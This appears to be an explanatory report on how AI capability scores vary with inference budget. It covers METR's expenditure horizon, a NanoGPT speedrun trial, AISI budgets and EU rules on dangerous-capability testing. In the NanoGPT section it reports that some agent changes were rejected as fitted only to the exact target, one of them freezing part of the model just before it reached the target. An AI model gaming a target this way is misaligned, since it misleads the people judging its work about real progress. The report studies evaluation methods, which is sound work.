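Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested the prediction that tokens per correct answer would grow faster than human solving time, and found that they grew more slowly. However, the models' chance of success fell exponentially with human solving time, reaching 50% at problems that take strong human solvers only a few hours. On these problems, making the models more reliable would probably lengthen their time horizons more than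 giving them extra tokens per attempt.

### One exponent for a whole curve

Even for a single battery, one exponent is only an approximation. In both the T-105's ratings and the lead-acid model of Sulzer and colleagues, the capacity gains shrink as discharges get longer.

Curves for AI models seem to bend in the same direction, and more sharply. Toby Ord commented on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research that the early part of the curve is often even steeper than the proportional growth Greenblatt described. Ord estimated by eye from METR's chart that the time horizon for some models grew as the fifth power of the budget or faster, so doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by at least 32. The returns become poor at larger budgets.

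*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. It tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated solution.

Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all of equal quality on average, the best of the eleven comes from the side with ten attempts ten times out of eleven. Those odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points. Several agent systems improved faster than this at small budgets, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. All kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but their gains per tenfold increase shrank. If this trend continues, extra tokens will still help, but one long attempt will no longer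 improve faster than independent ones.

A logarithmic score curve, like the one AISI found on its hacking tasks, is compatible with a power law for the time horizon. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks that take people between one and two hours, 20 between two and four, 20 between four and eight, and so on. If an agent solves ten more tasks with each doubling of its budget, always the shortest ones left, its score rises logarithmically with the budget. The longest task it can solve doubles in length with every two doublings of the budget, so that length grows as the budget to the power 0.5.

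A power law for time horizon can come partly from the scale on which testers measure tasks. METR treats it as an open question in each domain whether returns to spending are logarithmic, follow a power law or show no consistent pattern.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Peukert's law shows that a rating from a single test can mislead anyone who uses the battery differently, and it provides a formula for converting between conditions. Because of the differences described below, the formula applies less well to AI models than the warning about single ratings does.

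#### A model is not used up

A battery stores a fixed amount of acid, lead and lead dioxide, and a discharge consumes them. A T-105 won't deliver much more than 250 ampere-hours, however slowly someone drains it. Running a model doesn't use up its parameters, even over a billion tokens, and its user can start another task immediately or run a hundred copies in parallel. An agent's context window does fill up during an attempt, but a new attempt starts with an empty one.

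A tester therefore can't calculate how much of a model's capability went unused in a short attempt. The battery in the earlier calculation has up to 45 of its 100 ampere-hours left after a fast discharge. When a model fails at a small budget, the tester can only find out what more it can do by running it for longer, and it may fail again.

The warning still applies, since it requires only that results change with test conditions. The formula isn't weakened either, because it has no term for a fixed stock. It already fails for batteries at tiny currents, where it predicts unlimited capacity.

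#### A larger budget can do harm

When k is above 1, Peukert's formula always predicts that a slower discharge delivers more charge. Real batteries can deviate from this when they are discharged very slowly or are very cold.

With AI models, the harm can happen in ordinary conditions. Gema and colleagues showed in their distraction experiments that long reasoning can lead a model away from an easy answer. Peukert's formula fails wherever a score curve slopes downwards. Fitting it to the curves of McFadyen and colleagues would hide this problem, because their scoring method prevents those curves from falling.

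This makes the warning more important, because giving a model more tokens than the tester did will probably improve the result but may make it worse, whereas a battery drained a little more slowly than in its maker's test will usually deliver at least its rated capacity.

#### Curves differ by task, feedback and model

Battery exponents also vary with type, temperature and age, but a buyer who knows a battery is AGM can assume an exponent between 1.05 and 1.15 and not be far wrong. There are no comparable typical ranges for inference budgets.

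The six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained far more from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam than on HealthBench. A model's gains on the same questions can also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 was still improving at 5 million tokens when it was told whether its answers were right, but not without that feedback.

The curve also changes between model generations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found a plateau in every release period it examined. Over time, scores rose at all budgets and the largest useful budget grew, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. An exponent measured on last year's models may therefore be wrong for this year's.

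Delivered capability also depends on training computation. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to make up for it. This ratio varies by task, since larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gain more on easy ones.

AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A correction based on the average improvement would be wrong for those tasks.

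The formula therefore can't be used with a borrowed exponent to convert a score from one budget to another. The warning about single scores also has limits. METR considers a single score sufficient when spending barely affects it, provided the budget was reasonable. HealthBench seems to meet that condition, at least in the set-up McFadyen and colleagues used, so a single score for it needn't mislead anyone about budget.

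#### A benchmark contains many tasks

Peukert discharged individual batteries, while a benchmark score averages results from many tasks. The average can follow a quite different curve from the one for any single task, as it can when a model attempts each task repeatedly.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, examined how success changes with serial token use in two sets of agent tests. The overall success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. For a single task, the curve was closer to an S, staying low until the budget was about large enough, rising over a fairly narrow range and then flattening. The smooth overall curve came from adding up many of these S-shaped curves, which rose at different budgets.

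The rise on each task is steep because successful attempts at the same task need similar numbers of tokens. Independent retries are much less predictable. If each attempt has a small, fixed chance of success, the number needed for a first success varies about 22-fold across the middle 80% of cases. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore treat serial and parallel token use as following different curves. A battery has no equivalent choice between one long discharge and many short ones that each start from a full charge.

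An exponent fitted to a benchmark thus describes both the model and the selection of tasks. Adding more ten-hour tasks would change the exponent even if the model stayed the same. This weakens the formula further, but gives a user with one particular task an extra reason for caution. Doubling the budget may add only a few points to the overall benchmark score, while on that user's task it may make no difference or turn almost certain failure into likely success.

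#### No known mechanism sets the exponent

A physical process limits fast discharge in batteries, though researchers disagree about the details. In the circuit model of Cree and colleagues, k is 1/α, and α is 1 for an ordinary capacitor. Engineers often represent diffusion with a component whose α is 0.5. A battery that behaved like that component alone would have k = 2, so a discharge 20 times as long would deliver about 4.5 times the charge. Real batteries have lower exponents in normal use because they mostly behave more like an ordinary capacitor.

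AISI's figures correspond to an α of 0.35, below the value for diffusion. Galushkin and colleagues measured exponents of 5.0 to 6.8 in lithium-ion cells at extreme currents, so a large exponent alone doesn't rule out the formula. But α doesn't describe anything inside a language model. The horizon's growth probably depends on how much work longer tasks involve, how often the agent makes mistakes and whether it can detect them. Any of these could change with the next model or benchmark.

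Without a mechanism that explains the formula, there is little reason to trust it beyond the budgets that testers have measured. Sulzer and colleagues could model a battery's capacity at different currents from the physical properties of its materials. Jorgensen and colleagues have a simpler mathematical model of single tasks, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new AI model would solve.

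The warning holds even if the mechanism is unknown. Peukert derived his rule from measurements, and battery buyers could use it to see why the discharge rate mattered without knowing what determined the exponent.

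## Reporting capability across a range of budgets

No formula converts a model's score from one inference budget to another, so testers have to measure at several budgets and decide what to publish. Trojan handles a similar problem by printing four capacities for one battery. The most complete report for an AI model is its whole curve of score against budget, which McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing with the test conditions. But someone comparing twenty models usually wants one number for each, and different ways of reducing a curve to one number can rank the same models differently.

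### Ways to summarise a score curve

METR reviewed these measures in July 2026. Most benchmarks use the score at a fixed budget. This works when the score levels off before that budget is reached, but not when it is still rising there. A small budget can still be sensible when a large one would let every model solve nearly every task, since the scores would then hardly differ.

Testers can instead raise the budget until further increases barely improve the score, and report the score at that plateau. METR chose the token limits for its original time horizons this way. The plateau score is the best the model can do in that set-up, but some curves never level off within any budget the tester can afford.

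Another option is to fix the score and report the cost of reaching it, which is useful for tracking prices. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls about 73-fold a year. This is the median across several target scores, and the rate varies a lot between them. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, but this drops to 27-fold when one target, distorted by the very expensive o1, is excluded. This method also gives no figure for a model that never reaches the target, and an easy target doesn't show progress on hard tasks.

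Returns to spending describe how steeply the score rises with budget. For a logarithmic curve, this is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in budget. For a power law, it is the percentage increase in score for each 1% increase in budget. If the curve follows neither pattern, the figure depends on the range of budgets measured. Returns can be steep simply because a model starts from a very low score.

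A user who knows what a better score is worth can subtract the cost from that value and compare models, each at its best budget. The result applies only to users who value the score the same way. The value of an extra point can also change quickly near 100%. For example, going from 95% to 99% adds only 4 points but cuts failures to a fifth.

The remaining measures compare the model with people. METR's time horizon uses whether an agent passes or fails tasks of different lengths. A continuous version estimates how long a person would need to reach the agent's score on one task. This gets more information from each run, but requires data on how people's scores rise with time, not just one human result. Another measure divides what a person would cost by what the model costs for the same score. This ratio still works when a model beats people at every budget, a case in which some of the other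 human comparisons become meaningless.

### Two models whose curves cross

The scores below are invented and are for a single task marked from 0 to 100. The person costs $100 an hour. Each curve is a straight line between the listed budgets on a logarithmic budget axis.

| Spending | Model A | Model B | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| $10 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
| $100 | 60 | 55 | 20 |
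| $1,000 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

Model A does well on a small budget and stops improving at $100. Model B starts badly but gains 20 points each time the budget grows tenfold, and it overtakes A at about $180. The next table applies METR's measures to both.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 55 | 35 | A |
| Score at $1,000 | 60 | 75 | B |
| Score at the plateau | 60 | No plateau by $1,000 | Unclear |
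| Cost of reaching 40 | $1 | $18 | A |
| Cost of reaching 70 | Never reaches it | $560 | B |
| Points gained from $100 to $1,000 | 0 | 20 | B |
| Score minus cost, if a point is worth $1 | 46 | 25 | A |
| Score minus cost, if a point is worth $100 | 59 | 65 | B |
| Human time for the same score, at $10 | 3.8 hours | 1.8 hours | A |
| Human time for the same score, at $1,000 | 4.6 hours | 8.3 hours | B |
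| Budget at which a person catches up | $460 | $750 | B |
| Largest saving compared with a person | $390 | $290 | A |

The two bottom rows rank the models differently, even though both use the whole curve and the same human data. Model A reaches about 58 points for $35, while a person would need about $425 to reach that score. Model B needs $144, so it saves less. But B keeps improving after A has stopped, so a person needs a larger budget to catch up with B.

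A company with thousands of small jobs should prefer model A, and a company with one hard problem and $1,000 to spend should prefer model B. Either company could work this out from the first table. If a developer published only one row of the second table, at least one of the two companies could choose the wrong model.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR calls the budget in the second-to-last row the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a skilled person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves a larger improvement than the person on smaller budgets and a smaller one on larger budgets.

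This measure assumes that an agent's returns shrink faster than a person's, a pattern that RE-Bench and PaperBench both found. If an agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross and the measure is undefined. When the curves have similar slopes where they cross, a small error in either can move the crossing point a long way.

An agent that beats a person with $1,000 to spend may not beat a person with $2,000 when it is run twice. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks most of them on its first run and finds few left on its second. For the same reason, an agent's expenditure horizon will look shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

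#### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records with known times. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded that to $2,500.

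The true number of hours per record could be much higher, because METR left out about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, which covered the model and 32 GPUs for its experiments. Every run appeared to make progress. But training times vary by chance, and an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep a lucky one. METR therefore did more than 40 reruns of every version reported as an improvement.

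After these checks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some others because they worked only for this exact target. One such change froze part of the model just before it reached the target.

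The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure is larger than the run's $10,000 budget, so it seems to depend on the assumption that further spending would have added nothing.

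METR argues that the order of the models is roughly stable and that an imperfect measure is better than none. This is reasonable for distinguishing GPT-5 from Opus 4.8, but less convincing for distinguishing Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5, since METR reports only one run of each. The percentage gain is steadier than the horizon and is worth reporting alongside it.

Testers should make the same check on any score curve that keeps the best result so far.

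### Tokens, money or time

METR prefers to measure budgets in money, partly because a token budget can leave out most of the cost. In most of the NanoGPT runs, experiments on GPUs accounted for about 70% to 90% of what METR spent. Money also allows a direct comparison with people, who don't use tokens.

The drawback of stating budgets in dollars is that prices change. If the cost of reaching a given score really falls 73-fold in a year, a result that costs $100 today will cost less than $2 a year from now. Much of that fall comes from newer models that need less computation, so the price of an existing model may fall much more slowly. Even so, a budget of "$100 per task" means little without a date and the prices at the time.

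Token counts don't change with prices, so they are better for repeating a test on the same model. They are less useful for comparing models, because a large model's tokens cost more than a small model's. Testers also count tokens differently, as with the two 5-million-token caps described earlier.

Elapsed time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, but it is a poor measure of computation because an agent can use more machines at once. In earlier versions of the NanoGPT runs, each agent had one machine with eight GPUs. Agents with four machines and tools for running experiments in parallel spent money on inference about twice as fast, so a five-day limit would have allowed different amounts of work in the two set-ups.

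A report can avoid most of these problems by listing the tokens of each type, the money spent on everything else, and the time taken. Readers can then work out the cost at current prices. A report can also convert money into hours of human work at a fixed wage, but METR finds this awkward when much of the money was spent on experiments.

### How large a budget is enough

Measuring a score curve costs more than measuring a single score, and most of the money goes to the runs with the largest budgets. METR's six NanoGPT runs, one attempt per model at one task, would have cost $60,000 if they had all used their full budgets.

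Testers sometimes learn very little from a larger inference budget, as with the extra tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. But with a much smaller budget on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, they would have missed every completion.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" to avoid both mistakes. It checks whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising as the budget grows. It also reports how reliably the model solves tasks at each budget. Together, these measurements can help distinguish a weak model from a capable one that ran out of tokens.

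It is hard to tell when a curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 points. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success from that doubling adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so two extra successes in 500 attempts are enough for the curve to count as still rising.

Each FrontierMath curve is based on only 60 attempts, so a single late success adds 1.7 points, equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. Whether such a curve counts as flat could easily depend on chance, and only more tasks or attempts would fix this.

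An estimate of the smallest informative budget also goes out of date. MIRI found that the largest useful budget has generally grown over time, so a budget that was enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

Testers could save a lot of money if they could run a model at small budgets and predict its score at large ones. AISI is developing methods for this, but still lists it as an open question.

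Reporting capability across a range of budgets could work where benchmark scores rise smoothly with the budget. The relationship between how long a task takes people and how many tokens a model uses on it might also show which additional tasks the model could complete with a larger budget.

The two invented models show how a simple forecast can go wrong. Between $1 and $10, model A gains 15 points and model B gains 20. If each model repeated its gain with every tenfold increase in budget, A would score 85 at $1,000 and B would score 75. B does score 75, but A scores only 60. The forecast picks the wrong model because nothing in A's scores at $1 and $10 shows that its curve is about to flatten.

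Forecasts can also be too low, because the curve for a single task can rise suddenly. Ten failures at a small budget look the same whether the model would succeed with three times as many tokens or never. On The Last Ones, there were no completions at small budgets on which to base a forecast. Counting how many of the 32 stages an agent completes provides more information, but a model might still get stuck at a later stage.

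MIRI found that scores level off in every release period, but this doesn't establish a limit on how wrong a forecast could be. MIRI's curves join the best models at each level of token use, which are often different models, so they don't show where any particular model would stop improving if it had more tokens. The benchmarks are also mostly sets of questions, whereas the curves for AISI's short hacking tasks had not levelled off.

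For now, forecasts are more useful for deciding where to spend money than for replacing expensive runs. A tester can run every task on a small budget, then rerun a sample of the failed tasks on a large one. If the model does much better on the sample than forecast, the other failed tasks need large budgets too. Testers can also try a forecasting method on older models first, by hiding their large-budget results and checking whether the method predicts them.

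### Which budget a dangerous-capability test needs

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. The test's inference budget should depend on what an attacker could spend, which may be far more than an ordinary customer would.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains why typical spending is a poor guide. A business runs a model on many tasks, so it cares about the cost of each one, but someone who wants to build a weapon may need good answers to only a few questions and can spend heavily on them. If more inference makes models more capable, more of them become good enough for that purpose.

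Attackers have different resources, so one budget can't represent them all. A danger that appears only at $10,000 per attempt threatens fewer targets than one that appears at $10, but may still be serious enough to affect the decision to release a model.

OpenAI's Noam Brown proposes testing models by plotting their performance against computation. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use of large amounts of computation. With a curve, a company could look up a model's performance at each attacker's likely budget, and check again when prices fall or when it learns that attackers have more money than it thought.

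The proposal leaves open how much computation is "realistic". No company can test at every budget an attacker might use, and very large runs would delay every release. One workable rule is to test at the largest budget a plausible attacker could afford during the model's expected life, allowing for falling prices. If the danger signs are still increasing at that budget, the company should treat the result as a minimum and add a safety margin.

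The choice of budget also affects which models face close scrutiny. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations of training computation to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. A model trained with somewhat less computation can make up part of the difference with extra inference. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve results as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. MIRI's data show similar limits, and the post concludes that training thresholds are still useful if regulators allow for gains from inference.

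### What current rules require

The most detailed public text on reporting capability across a range of budgets is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offers the July 2025 version and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

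Several of the chapter's provisions deal with inference budgets:

- When companies test for dangerous capabilities, they must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model. The chapter gives adapting the computation used at test time as an example.
- The tests must at least match what relevant attackers could get out of the model, as well as the way customers will probably use it.
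- Each company's report to the EU's AI Office must explain how it got the model to show its abilities, and how scores compare across test settings.
- Companies must add a safety margin that allows for tests that may have underestimated the model.
- If a change undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, it must update the report. More inference computation is one of the listed examples.

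The last provision covers a case that a single test before release would miss. A company might add a mode that uses much more computation on each question without changing the underlying model. If the extra computation undermines the earlier safety case, the company has to reassess the risks before it offers the new mode.

The testing rules don't specify a budget in tokens or money. Elsewhere, the chapter describes one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That definition is for protecting models against theft, but it gives an idea of scale. A tenth of that money would pay for about 10,000 of AISI's 50-million-token hacking attempts, which cost $10 each on average.

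Leaving out a fixed number is defensible because it would soon be out of date, but companies can then follow the same rule with very different tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable freedom in how they test for biological risks, and that differences in methods and reporting make the results hard to compare.

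Companies that signed the Code must describe their tests to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions in case it asks. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing separately, which is only partly right for these signatories. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks, so an outside researcher may be unable to tell how large a budget was behind a claim that a model is safe.

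Companies' own policies share the Code's general aim. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies intend to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their full capabilities. That intention doesn't determine how many tokens or attempts an agent should get.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives some evidence of how developers have applied it, comparing eight developers' practices with the Code. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests, and results that count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are better than one attempt under a tight limit. But five attempts may be far fewer than an attacker would make, and a flexible limit is informative only if the developer also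 reports how many tokens the model used and whether its score was still rising.
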